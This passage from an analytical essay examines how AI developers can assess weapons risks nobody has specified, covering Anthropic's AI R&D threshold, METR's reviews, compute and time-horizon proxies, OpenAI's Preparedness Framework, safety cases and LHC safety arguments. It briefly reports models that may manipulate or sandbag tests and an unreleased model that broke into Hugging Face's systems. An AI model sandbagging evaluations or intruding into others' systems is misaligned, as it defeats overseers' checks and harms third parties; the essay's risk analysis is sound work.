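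If the threshold is met, Anthropic plans to complete ambitious research on protecting its systems from the world's best-resourced attackers. It also plans to log all critical AI development and have AI search the logs for security threats and suspicious behaviour by staff or the AI systems themselves. It would test its models' behaviour and goals systematically and publish the findings, with review by at least one outside expert. It recommends a more demanding standard for the industry as a whole, under which developers should make a strong argument that no user, even one backed by a leading state, would become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using or stealing the model.

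Anthropic does not promise to meet that standard if its competitors don't. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* (2026) recounts that the company's original 2023 policy was stricter, committing it to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Anthropic now commits to delaying only in certain cases, mainly if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a model over the research threshold, or strong evidence that all competitors that will soon have one also have strong safeguards. It says it may also pause in other cases.

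### Has Anthropic reached the threshold?

In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross an earlier version of the threshold. It admitted that confidently ruling out a crossing was getting harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". The same month, it argued in a risk report that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research in any field, which is close to the general argument for clearing a model. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the argument with access to some unpublished material. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

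Anthropic cleared its next models too, finding in July that Claude Opus 5 was not close to substituting for its research staff and estimating in August that progress had accelerated by less than a factor of two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), METR's reviewers calculated from the unpublished version of the August report that progress had accelerated 1.97-fold. Most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, still leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold by then.

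METR also published the results of an 11-week investigation inside Anthropic. Since October 2025, scores on a combined index of benchmarks had risen at 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR's best guess was that AI caused about 80 per cent of the speed-up. Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

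Anthropic judged in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which describes the model's test results and is dated 9 November, that the model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". On 10 November, it said in a filing for its planned stock market listing that it had determined that the threshold was met. Zinner points out that both can be true. The card concerns a single model, while the filing relies on what Anthropic expects of future models and its overall rate of progress. The filing did not specify which models, how much acceleration Anthropic expected, or when.

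Some observers think the company was late. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) disputes the card's conclusion, citing METR's estimate from a few days before. Another Mowshowitz post, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who thought the company had already crossed the line for dramatic acceleration. But METR's confidence interval runs from well below a doubling to well above it, so the benchmark data alone cannot settle the matter. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions but wrote that it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up research.

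The dispute weakens the case for using research ability as a warning sign, because AI research is supposed to be the easy field to assess. Anthropic has its own models, researchers and years of data, yet in November it still could not say with confidence whether its newest model had crossed the threshold. Its warnings may also come late. Zinner compared successive versions of the filing and found that in October Anthropic warned investors it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards, and a week later added that this had happened before.

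Different measures of the same research also give very different results. Anthropic's engineers added more than 45 times as much code per person per day in the third quarter of 2026 as they averaged in 2024, according to Infobae's *Claude ya programa más del 90% del código de Anthropic* (2026). Employees who used the strongest internal model told METR that they were on average about 12 times as productive as without AI. Yet the company's models improved at only about twice their former rate. Lines of code or employees' estimates would therefore suggest a far larger change in research ability than the models' rate of improvement does.

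METR's estimate also covers only tasks with a clear goal and a clear way to judge success, and a search for a new mechanism of harm has neither. Anthropic's threshold nominally covers weapons development too, but the company has published no test of research ability in that field. People can no longer rely on the threshold to clear Anthropic's future models, but they also have no evidence that those models will be good at weapons research.

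### Computing power and time horizons

Other general proxies are easier to apply. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train it. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The developer may argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission may apply the same rules to models below the threshold.

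This rule is useful for unspecified threats because nobody has to describe a weapon to apply it. A developer also knows roughly how much computing power a model will need before training begins, so it can prepare safeguards before there is a model to steal. The developer can't get a lower result by testing the model badly.

But computing power is an input, and developers keep learning to do more with it. In Anthropic's example, training efficiency triples each year. At that pace, matching a model that took 10^25 operations to train would take only about 1.1 × 10^24 two years later, well below the European threshold. Anthropic's figure is illustrative rather than measured, but any steady gain in efficiency has the same effect. Legislators would have to keep lowering the threshold to cover equally capable models, and each reduction would bring many more developers under the rules.

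A regulator who tracks only the computing power used for training could also miss faster progress. Anthropic's models have improved nearly twice as fast since October 2025, and METR was confident that this did not come from a faster increase in training compute. The regulator would have seen much the same trend in compute as before.

Time horizons come closer to measuring research ability itself. METR introduced this measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), using the time skilled people take to complete each task. A model with a one-hour horizon succeeds about half the time at tasks that take an expert an hour. Research projects take people weeks or years, so a model with a short horizon is unlikely to carry one out alone, whatever the subject.

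Time horizons have two main problems as a way to rule out a model's ability to help invent unknown weapons. First, METR's tasks come mostly from software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and horizons vary a great deal between fields. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found that horizons for operating a computer through its screen were about 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and reasoning tasks. A long horizon in software is therefore weak evidence of ability in laboratory work. Second, the measure becomes imprecise once models can complete most of the longest tasks, and new tasks that take an expert several weeks are expensive to create.

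A model with a short time horizon could still provide uplift. For example, a model that can only do ten-minute tasks might answer the one question holding up a chemist's project. Of the general proxies, time horizon seems the best for judging whether a model could complete a project on its own, but it is much weaker evidence of how much the model could help an expert.

### Do general and hazardous abilities rise together?

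All these proxies assume that a model's abilities rise more or less together. If they do, weak general results are good evidence that a model is also weak at tasks nobody has tested. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) applied principal component analysis to the results of about a hundred publicly available models. This method looks for a few underlying scores that account for most of the differences in a larger set of results. A single score accounted for nearly 80 per cent of the variation across standard benchmarks, and three scores for about 97 per cent.

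*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) compared models' general ability with their hazardous knowledge. Its score for general ability explained about three-quarters of the variation in standard benchmarks. Models with higher scores also did better on multiple-choice questions about knowledge useful for biological, chemical and cyber weapons. The result is now old, and multiple-choice questions test only what a model knows, but it is direct evidence that some hazardous ability rises with general ability.

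A strong correlation between general ability and a hazardous ability would be very useful for clearing models, and a moderate one would be less useful. Suppose that both abilities follow a bell curve. About 16 per cent of all models would be more than one standard deviation above average at the hazardous task. Among models with exactly average general ability, the figure would be about 1 per cent if general ability explained 80 per cent of the variation in the hazardous ability, and about 8 per cent if it explained half.

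The correlations come from samples that include both very weak and very strong models, so they overstate how closely abilities are linked among the strongest models. If the frontier models that a developer has to judge varied in general ability only 30 per cent as much as the whole sample, and everything else stayed the same, general ability would explain about 26 per cent of the variation instead of 80 per cent. The proxy therefore works best for telling a small old model from a large new one, where there is least doubt about the answer.

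In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025), Epoch's Greg Burnham analysed the results of newer models. After general ability, the largest difference between them was that Anthropic's Claude models were relatively good at long tasks with software tools and relatively weak at vision and mathematics. Developers train their models for different purposes, and the resulting differences may grow. A company that trained a model heavily on weapons research could produce a much more dangerous system than expected from its general score.

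In a small test of a frontier model, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos 5.2 to teams of experts in two exercises, one on viruses that infect bacteria and the other on rare-earth elements. According to the system card, as quoted by Mowshowitz, 13 of the 16 participants in the virus exercise and 14 of the 16 in the other said they could not have finished within the allotted 16 hours without the model. Yet no report has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility in this exercise, with this or any earlier model. Anthropic found the model good at literature review and computational analysis but poor at judging how new an idea was.

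Around the same time, Anthropic decided that its AI research was accelerating enough to meet one threshold, but Mythos 5.2 did not reach the company's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. This fits the company's view that AI systems become good at AI research before they become good at other fields. Research ability has to come first if it is to serve as a warning sign. But this is a single case, and most of the evidence comes from the company's own judgements.

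In *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap* (2026), Rebecca Hersman, a former director of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, and Cassidy Nelson, a biosecurity specialist, argue that a narrower proxy, a test for pandemic viruses, cannot stand in for tests of other weapons because the technical steps are different. Making and using sarin, for example, has little in common with making a virus that spreads between people. They object that developers concentrate on a lone terrorist who makes a pandemic virus and give much less attention to organised groups, states and other weapons. They want separate tests for chemical weapons, improvised explosives and biological agents that do not spread.

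They do not measure how well results on one weapon predict results on another, and Ren and colleagues' findings suggest that models' knowledge of different hazards rises together. Their argument is stronger for the practical steps, since a model could know a great deal about viruses and still give bad advice about a chemical reactor. The argument also poses a smaller problem for using general research ability as a warning sign. If a developer can learn little about a model's ability to help with sarin from a virus test, they are unlikely to learn much from a test of how well it designs machine-learning experiments, unless the score is very low.

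Hersman and Nelson also worry that a system designed to react only to an apocalypse will miss the earlier warning signs. An attacker who tries out AI on a chemical or explosive attack today might be practising for a biological one. Anthropic's research threshold is unusually prone to this weakness, because a model could help with many serious attacks before it could replace a company's research staff.

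### Clearing a model and flagging a model

A hypothetical example shows how informative a general proxy can be. Suppose that 2 of 100 models could really help to invent a new class of weapon, and that a test of general research ability flags 95 per cent of the dangerous models and 40 per cent of the harmless ones. On average, the test flags 1.9 dangerous models and 39.2 harmless ones, so only about 5 per cent of the flagged models are dangerous. It clears about 59 models, of which about 0.2 per cent are dangerous.

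Before the test, a model had a 2 per cent chance of being dangerous. Flagging it a little more than doubles that chance, while clearing it cuts the chance to about a twelfth. The proxy is therefore good for clearing models but poor for identifying dangerous ones. This is partly because dangerous models are rare in the example, so even with a modest rate of false alarms, the test flags many more harmless models than dangerous ones.

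Everything depends on the two rates, as other made-up cases with the same 100 models show:

| Dangerous models flagged | Harmless models flagged | Total flagged | Dangerous, among those flagged | Dangerous, among those cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 40% | 41 | 4.6% | 0.2% |
| 70% | 40% | 41 | 3.4% | 1.0% |
| 95% | 90% | 90 | 2.1% | 1.0% |
| 95% | 95% | 95 | 2.0% | 2.0% |

If the test catches only 70 per cent of dangerous models, a cleared model is half as likely to be dangerous as an untested one, which is little reassurance. If the test flags 95 per cent of dangerous models and 95 per cent of harmless ones, it provides no information, yet a developer could make it look excellent by reporting only the detection rate.

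Nobody can directly measure the detection rate for an unspecified threat, because there is no set of models known to be capable of inventing new classes of weapon to test against. The 95 per cent figure has to come from the argument that all weapons require research ability, supported by evidence about known hazards. If that argument is wrong for some kind of weapon, the test will miss the models that could help invent it, and the developer will record them as successfully cleared.

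The flagged models need further study. Suppose a slower test catches 80 per cent of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the others. About five models would still be flagged, and 28 per cent of them would be dangerous. The quick proxy would have saved the developer from running the slow test on 59 models. But the slow test has to examine something more specific than research ability, so somebody still has to decide which fields and harms it should cover.

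### If every useful model is flagged

People buy AI models largely because the models can do difficult intellectual work. A critic could therefore argue that the proxy will flag every model worth selling, so a developer would learn nothing about a particular model from the warning. The table partly supports this criticism, since the proxy becomes useless as the share of harmless models it flags approaches 95 per cent.

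Raising the threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more of the dangerous models. Every individual model so far has fallen below Anthropic's threshold, but a model below it might still help with a discovery like Schrader's. A threshold set at the level of a competent industrial chemist might catch such a model, but by late 2026 it would probably flag every frontier model. Uncertain measurements would add to the false alarms, because a developer that followed OpenAI's cautious practice in doubtful cases, with a proxy as imprecise as AI research, would flag models well before they reached the threshold.

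Defenders of the proxy have a partial answer. Most AI models are far from the frontier, and a low threshold would still clear many of them, including small models that people run on their own computers. Checking these models before release matters because nobody can recall a model once its developer has released it openly. Using several thresholds, as Anthropic suggests, would also keep some information that a single threshold loses. If nearly all frontier models could help someone invent a weapon, the flags would not be false alarms, but the developer would still need another method for its most important models.

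### Safeguards against a weapon with no name

A developer that knows which weapon it fears can train a program to recognise requests about it, as Anthropic does for biology and cybersecurity. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two are the same underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards in both fields and is open to everyone, while organisations have to apply to use Mythos. But nobody can train a filter to block requests about a weapon that no one has described. A developer might reasonably ask why it should test for general research ability if a warning leads to no action.

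Some of the safeguards that Anthropic attaches to its research threshold work even when no one has identified the threat. Better security makes a model harder to steal, whatever the thief wants it for. Complete logs let investigators look back once they know what to look for. Outside review can expose weak reasoning about any kind of risk. The company can also slow down. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that at the end of November 2026 the company postponed training its next frontier model from November to January. It moved more than 100 additional employees to safety work and set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay and that the company wanted to meet a higher standard before training the next generation.

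Other safeguards on the list still depend on named threats. One of Anthropic's goals was to become better at finding ways round its own safeguards than the outsiders it pays to do so. It marked the goal as complete on 6 October, after comparing an automated system with outsiders' attempts to defeat its filters for biological weapons (*Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, 2026). This work is useful, but it protects against a danger Anthropic had already described.

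General safeguards, such as restricted access or a delayed release, also affect every user, while a filter for one subject affects only the few people who ask about it. In the main example, a flagged model has only a one in twenty chance of being dangerous. A developer would accept general restrictions more readily if the chance were one in four. So the proxy is best suited to triggering measures that place little burden on users or are worth having anyway, such as protection against theft and good records. It is a weak basis for withholding a model from the public.

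### Specialised tools and hidden abilities

A test of general research ability would miss the risk of a new weapon developed using a program that does only one thing. MegaSyn, which generated 40,000 toxic molecules in 2022, could not have written a research plan or passed an exam in any subject. It would have scored close to zero on every proxy described here, and it used far less computing power than the European threshold.

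However, specialised tools are more likely to lead to a new agent within a known category than to a new class of weapon, because they depend on a chosen goal and existing data, as MegaSyn did. The original idea has to come from the people who choose the goal, or from a general model that helps them choose it.

Raman and colleagues warn about current models working together with smaller specialised tools, and this risk is harder to dismiss. A general model of moderate ability might run a chemistry program, read the output and suggest what to try next, and the two together could achieve more than either alone. Testers can give the model such tools during the test, but only the ones they know about, and someone may release a better one soon afterwards.

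A model might also hide what it can do. Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that AI systems may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate testing, and that by the time they meet the research threshold, they might carry out much of the analysis behind the company's risk assessments. It therefore wants very high standards of evidence at that stage. Hidden ability is a bigger problem for clearing models than for flagging them, because a model that deliberately does badly on a research test looks exactly like a harmless one. The risk is probably small for weak models, for which clearance is already most convincing. For models near the threshold, a low score would need support from other evidence, such as what the model has achieved for researchers who were not testing it.

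## Can a threat that no one has specified be assessed at all?

A developer can test a model's general research ability without naming a weapon, but the result does not show which weapon the model might help to invent or how to guard against it. A sceptic can object that nothing more specific is possible:

1. To test an AI model, a developer has to give it a task.
2. The task has to come from a threat model.
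3. An unspecified threat has no threat model, by definition.
4. So there is no task. Without one, there is no score at which the developer should start to worry, no result that could prove a worried person wrong, and no way to tell which safeguard would help.

This argument seems right for targeted tests. If a model fails every known weapons task, someone who fears an unknown weapon can always reply that the danger lies elsewhere. Someone who denies the danger can't be refuted either until a weapon appears.

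The argument is weaker if assessment includes estimating a probability or deciding how careful to be. A household can keep emergency savings without listing every possible emergency, because it has a rough idea of how often something goes wrong.

### OpenAI's criteria for tracked risks

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* in effect incorporates the objection that an unspecified threat cannot be assessed. Under the April 2025 version, a danger must meet five criteria before OpenAI tracks it, and an unspecified threat cannot meet any of them. Besides being plausible and measurable, the danger must be "severe", which itself requires a plausible threat model. It must also be "net new", meaning that nobody could bring about the outcome "as described" with older tools, and this test requires a description. A danger needs a name even to become one of OpenAI's Research Categories.

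Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objects that OpenAI's policy covers only "specific named and measurable things that might go wrong". He worries that OpenAI will put off dealing with other dangers until it is too late. His example is persuasion, which OpenAI dropped from the policy in 2025. He argues that the harm could be irreversible because the AI would have persuaded people not to undo it. But OpenAI had already named persuasion and defined levels for it, so the example shows the policy excluding a known danger, which is a different problem from missing one that no one has specified.

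OpenAI is also a little more flexible than its criteria suggest. It tracks AI self-improvement partly because a rapid acceleration in AI could have "hard-to-predict severely harmful consequences". One sign of the Critical level is a model producing a new generation of AI in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, and keeping up that pace for several months. OpenAI can measure this because the cause is specific, even though much of the eventual harm is still undefined. So a threat model can leave the harm partly open if it is precise about what would lead to it. The same reasoning is behind using research ability as a warning sign.

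### The search for "unknown unknowns"

OpenAI was more ambitious at first. Its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) admitted that its list of risks was "almost certainly not exhaustive" and promised a continual search for unknown categories of catastrophic risk. The company would follow new research, watch for misuse of its models, and keep reviewing whether to add a category.

The 2023 list had four categories: cyberattack, CBRN, persuasion and model autonomy. OpenAI described them as the minimal set of "tripwires" for any catastrophe it could reasonably envision. If every route to catastrophe passed through at least one of them, watching all four would give a developer some warning even of a catastrophe it had never thought of, which would be a good answer to the sceptic. But OpenAI made the claim only for scenarios it could envision. A model that helped physicists find a new mechanism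 of harm might trigger none of the tripwires, because it might be poor at hacking and persuasion, unable to act alone, and no help with CBRN weapons.

The 2023 policy also contained an early warning that the 2025 version lacks. A model reached the High level if it enabled an expert to develop a new CBRN threat, even a weak one, because OpenAI regarded this as a leading indicator of catastrophic threats. In the 2025 version, High covers only help for novices with known biological and chemical threats. A new threat counts only at the Critical level, and only if it is highly dangerous. For assessing new agents, losing the old threshold probably matters more than losing the search for unknown unknowns, because the threshold gave testers something specific to look for.

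The 2025 version has no section on unknown unknowns, but OpenAI still consults outside experts, industry bodies and the US government about what to track. It has named new dangers since 2023, though none is a new kind of weapon. One of them is sandbagging, in which a model performs differently in a test than it would in real use.

In August 2026 OpenAI said it would change the policy again. One of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and another, Astra, had shown signs of critical cyber capability. Most of the policy dates from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI promises "a broader approach" in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), but the changes it describes concern monitoring, security and alignment (making AI systems behave as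 intended).

OpenAI seems not to have published a new version by mid-November, as its list of safety announcements for the five weeks to 9 November does not include one. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes isolating models during research and monitoring them closely inside the company. Isolation protects against an AI system that attacks something on its own, but does little to stop a scientist from using an idea from a model's answer elsewhere.

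### Incomplete lists in safety cases

The same difficulty affects safety cases. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes these as comprehensive, structured, evidence-based arguments about risk, like those that other safety-critical industries use. OpenAI treats them as a goal, and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes several kinds of argument a developer could make that a model is safe. The simplest is that the model can't cause a catastrophe. The developer lists the possible catastrophes, works out what a model would have to do to cause each one, and shows that this model can't do it. If the list leaves out a catastrophe, the conclusion can be false even when the developer is right about every catastrophe on the list.

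Suppose a developer's safety case lists ten threats and shows that each has at most a 0.1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. Together, the listed threats add up to at most 1 per cent. If unlisted threats add 5 per cent, the total is at most about 6 per cent. Making every listed threat ten times less likely lowers that limit only to about 5.1 per cent. The safety case would report a tenfold reduction in risk, but nearly all the remaining risk would come from threats it does not list.

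A developer could argue instead that the model is trustworthy and will not try to cause harm. That argument covers harms nobody has listed, but only if the model itself would have to choose to cause them. It does not cover a case like Schrader's. He wanted an insecticide and meant no harm, so even a perfectly well-behaved model might have helped him.

A better search can make the list of threats longer. Google DeepMind (2025), for example, includes "systematic risk identification" in its assessments. But drawing up a list carefully does not show that it is complete.

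### Describing the effect and leaving the mechanism open

One reply to the sceptic is that a threat can be specified by what it does. A developer could define the danger as anything that would let ten people with $100,000 kill 10,000 others. H. G. Wells did much the same for atomic explosions in 1914. A description of this kind meets some of OpenAI's criteria:

| Criterion | What OpenAI requires | A threat described only by its effect |
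|---|---|---|
| Plausible | A causal pathway from frontier AI to the harm | Fails |
| Measurable | Tests that closely track the potential for the harm | Fails |
| Severe | A plausible threat model that would create severe harm | Large enough, but has no threat model |
| Net new | An outcome that older tools cannot achieve at that scale, by that actor or for that cost | Can pass |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Harm that people feel at once, or that nobody can feasibly remedy | Can pass |

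This mainly lets assessors rank mechanisms once somebody proposes them, by how many people each could kill, how much it would cost and how hard it would be to stop. A government can also prepare for some effects without knowing the cause, since hospitals need spare beds after almost any attack that injures thousands.

Forecasters can also give a probability for an effect, and events can prove them wrong, though slowly. Suppose one forecaster gives an 18 per cent chance that such a weapon will appear within ten years, and another gives 5 per cent. If none appears, the result favours the second forecaster by only 0.95 to 0.82, or about 1.2 to 1, which is very little evidence about which of them to trust.

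Describing a threat only by its effect does not give testers a good task. They could ask a model for new ways to kill many people cheaply and have experts judge the answers, but without an experiment, the experts could seldom tell whether an unfamiliar mechanism would work. They might reject a correct idea, as leading physicists rejected Noddack's. A file of the most convincing answers would also be an information hazard, meaning that true information in it could cause harm if it spread.

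Safeguards have a similar limit. A developer could train a filter to block anyone who asks for a cheap way to kill thousands of people, whatever the method. The filter would stop attackers careless enough to state their purpose, but it would miss those who hide it and people like Schrader, who have a different purpose.

### Warning about a class of threats

Generous and colleagues, the Los Alamos researchers, argue that it is often easier to give a useful warning about a class of threats than to work out how to create one of them. Their example is an adversary finding a way to make new types of strategic weapon. They also think that focusing on specific threats can mislead, because it suggests that a country will be safe once it has dealt with each one.

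A person could reasonably dismiss every proposed new weapon and still take seriously the chance that one will appear. If there are a thousand possible new weapons, and each independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of appearing in the next decade, the chance that at least one appears is about 9.5 per cent. But nobody can count the possible weapons or estimate the chance of each, so in practice the probability has to come from another source, such as the rate at which new classes of weapon have appeared in the past.

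A warning can be useful without a precise probability if the remedy takes a long time. According to Generous and colleagues, even modest changes to American nuclear warheads typically take a decade. A government that waits for a specific threat to its deterrent may respond too late. Generous and colleagues suggest preparing a variety of weapons that do not share the weaknesses of the present ones, so that no single discovery could disable them all. Nobody would have to predict the discovery, but they admit that preparing these weapons could start a destabilising arms race.

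Some classes are more informative than others. "New strategic weapons" is too broad to help a planner much. Generous and colleagues also discuss weapons whose origin is very hard to trace. Deterrence depends on an attacker expecting to be caught, so these weapons threaten it however they work, and governments have a reason to improve their methods of tracing attacks.

The same paper also shows how little anyone can learn from a class-level warning. Generous and colleagues write that there is "almost no ability to forecast" future AI breakthroughs in harmful technologies. If the search they want the national laboratories to run succeeded, it would answer the sceptic's objection by turning an unspecified threat into a specified one, with a mechanism that scientists could test. A search that found nothing would be much harder to interpret, since the searchers might have looked in the wrong place.

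A warning about a class of weapon also does not show which AI models add to the risk. A 9.5 per cent chance that some new weapon will appear is a fact about the world, the same whichever model a developer is about to release. To decide whether to release a particular model, the developer needs evidence of how much that model changes the chance.

### Making the developer prove that a model is safe

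Another reply is to shift the burden of proof to developers. In *Affirmative Safety* (2024), Wasil, Clymer and colleagues propose that developers of high-risk AI should have to show that their activities keep certain risks below limits set by a regulator, and should not go ahead if their evidence is inadequate. The evidence could cover a model's behaviour, internal workings and training, as well as the company's security, safety culture and ability to respond to emergencies.

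This gives regulators a trigger for caution: when nobody knows whether a model is dangerous, the default is to wait. It also weakens developers' incentive to leave dangers unspecified. At OpenAI, a group of company leaders approves the threat models that determine which dangers the company measures. If a danger counts only once someone has written a threat model for it, the easiest course for a developer is not to write one. If the developer has to prove that its AI model is safe, the lack of a threat model is no longer enough to clear it.

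On 7 August 2026, OpenAI similarly treated its doubt about whether Astra had critical cyber capabilities as a reason for stricter security. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that, after more tests, the company concluded on 1 September that Astra did meet the threshold.

Further evidence might never rule out a threat that no one has specified. OpenAI's 2025 policy requires the company to halt development of a model at the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards. If the company applied that rule whenever it could not rule out an unspecified threat, it would have to stop work on every capable model, and no test result would allow it to resume.

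A duty to prove safety therefore cannot cover every conceivable harm. Wasil and colleagues limit it to "certain risks", which makes it workable but relies again on an incomplete list of threats. Part of their proposal avoids this problem, because a regulator can check, without knowing which weapon someone might build, whether a company could detect a theft, shut off access quickly or respond to an emergency. These checks can show whether the company is ready to act when a threat becomes clear, but not how likely it is that one exists or which discovery to look for.

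### What it costs to act on every fear, or on none

Precautions delay work and use computing power even when the threat is clear. After the Hugging Face attack and the first Astra results, OpenAI paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold. It estimates that its new monitoring takes roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as running the models it monitors. OpenAI could justify these measures with an actual attack and test results, and it could say which improvements would let work resume. Someone who wants a pause because of an unknown weapon has no such evidence and cannot say when the pause should end.

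If a fear counts just because nobody can disprove it, there is no limit to the fears that count, and they can justify opposite decisions. A new model might help someone invent a weapon that nobody has thought of, but it might equally help someone invent the defence, and withholding the model could leave the world without that defence. If both possibilities are completely unspecified, neither is a reason to act until there is some evidence that one is more likely or more serious than the other.

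The opposite policy is to ignore everything that is not on the list. In practice this treats the chance of an unlisted threat as zero, which the historical record makes hard to defend. The Allies in effect did this with nerve agents until 1945. Generous and colleagues note that governments have long been deeply reluctant to pay for protection against threats that may never arrive. They also admit that the American laboratories have not been effective in warning about AI, so even a warning that is easy to give can be ignored.

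Even a crude probability is enough to make some of these decisions. Suppose a new class of weapon would cause $1 trillion of damage, and a general precaution would halve that. At the historical rate of 0.02 new classes a year, the precaution would save an average of $10 billion a year. Across the confidence interval for that rate, the savings run from $1.25 billion to $35 billion. The precaution would therefore be worth having if it cost $1 billion a year, but not if it cost $100 billion. For costs within that range, the decision depends on the true rate, which can't be estimated precisely from history. If AI made new classes appear ten times as often, even the $100 billion precaution would break even.

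The damage and cost figures in this example are invented, but the same reasoning can justify cheap general safeguards when only a rough probability is available. A long halt to development needs evidence about a particular danger. A developer could also include a separate entry for unlisted threats in its safety case, with an estimate and the reasons for it. The estimate would probably be poor, but critics could challenge it, which they can't do if the developer leaves it out.

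## How do other fields put limits on dangers they cannot list?

A developer whose safety case includes an entry for unlisted threats needs a way to estimate the risk from them. Physicists, software testers and nuclear regulators have had to allow for dangers missing from their lists. Their methods do not require giving an AI model a task, so the objection that unspecified threats are untestable does not rule them out. Whether they work for weapons that AI might invent depends on certain conditions. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reports that established risk methods have so far been little used for frontier AI, though a few teams have adapted some from nuclear power and aviation.

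### Cosmic rays and particle colliders

Before the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) started up near Geneva in 2008, some people feared its collisions might destroy the Earth. They worried about microscopic black holes that would swallow the planet, "strangelets" that would turn ordinary matter into more strangelets, and bubbles of a lower-energy vacuum that would spread at the speed of light. Nobody could be sure this list was complete, because physicists had built the machine to look for things they had never seen.

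The main reply was an argument from natural precedent, which the physicists Piet Hut and Martin Rees had first used in 1983. Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008), in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, a report for the laboratory that runs the collider, set it out as follows:

1. A cosmic-ray particle with an energy of at least 10^17 electronvolts hits the atmosphere at least as hard, in the relevant sense, as two protons hit each other in the LHC.
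2. About 5 × 10^−14 such particles reach each square centimetre of the Earth every second. Over 4.5 billion years, that comes to more than 3 × 10^22.
3. Each of the LHC's two main detectors would see about 10^17 collisions in its planned lifetime.
4. Nature has therefore already run the equivalent of about 100,000 LHC programmes on the Earth, and the Earth is still here.

None of these steps depends on how a collision would do damage. If a mechanism needs only a sufficiently energetic collision, the conditions for it have already occurred, whether or not anyone has thought of it.

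By a common rule of thumb, if something has not happened in *n* trials, its chance per trial is below 3/*n* with 95 per cent confidence. By this rule, the Earth's record alone limits the risk from the whole LHC programme to about 1 in 33,000, which is hardly acceptable with the planet at stake. The Sun has 10,000 times the Earth's surface area, and its survival lowers the limit to about 1 in 330 million. Ellis and colleagues estimate that the equivalent of 10^31 LHC programmes has taken place in the visible universe.

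A cosmic ray hits something at rest, so whatever it creates flies on at high speed and might pass straight through the Earth, but the LHC's beams meet head-on and could create something slow enough to stay. Ellis and colleagues reply that an electrically charged black hole made by a cosmic ray would stop inside the Earth or the Sun anyway, and that white dwarfs and neutron stars are dense enough to stop a neutral one. If such black holes grew quickly, they would have destroyed those stars long ago.

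This reply is less general than the original argument because it depends on how black holes behave. The reviewers had to estimate how fast a black hole would absorb matter, and they assessed strangelets separately using data from an earlier collider. The original argument still fully applies to vacuum bubbles, since a bubble that spreads at the speed of light would be dangerous even if it did not start slowly.

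*The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal analysis, argues that the reviewers overstated their evidence. Their calculations depended on eight white dwarfs, yet the review concluded that black holes posed "no conceivable danger". The analysis also criticizes the reviewers for changing their main argument, since a 2003 review had relied on black holes evaporating. This criticism seems weaker, because Ellis and colleagues still expected evaporation and used the stars to cover the possibility that they were wrong.

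### When the safety argument may be wrong

A calculated risk is only the risk if the calculation is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, correct for this with a formula from basic probability theory:

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|¬A) × P(¬A)

Here X means that the catastrophe happens, A means that the safety argument is sound, and ¬A means that it is not. P(X|A) is the risk stated in the safety report, and P(X|¬A) is the risk if the argument is unsound.

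Suppose a report puts a risk at one in a billion, but there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that its argument fails, in which case the risk is one in ten thousand. The possibility of a mistake then adds a risk of one in ten million, which makes the total about a hundred times the report's figure. Refining the original calculation would hardly change that total.

Michelangelo Mangano, one of the LHC reviewers, spoke of probabilities below 10^−40 in a talk at Oxford, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). Such a figure may follow correctly from the physics, but nobody can be that confident that the physics is right.

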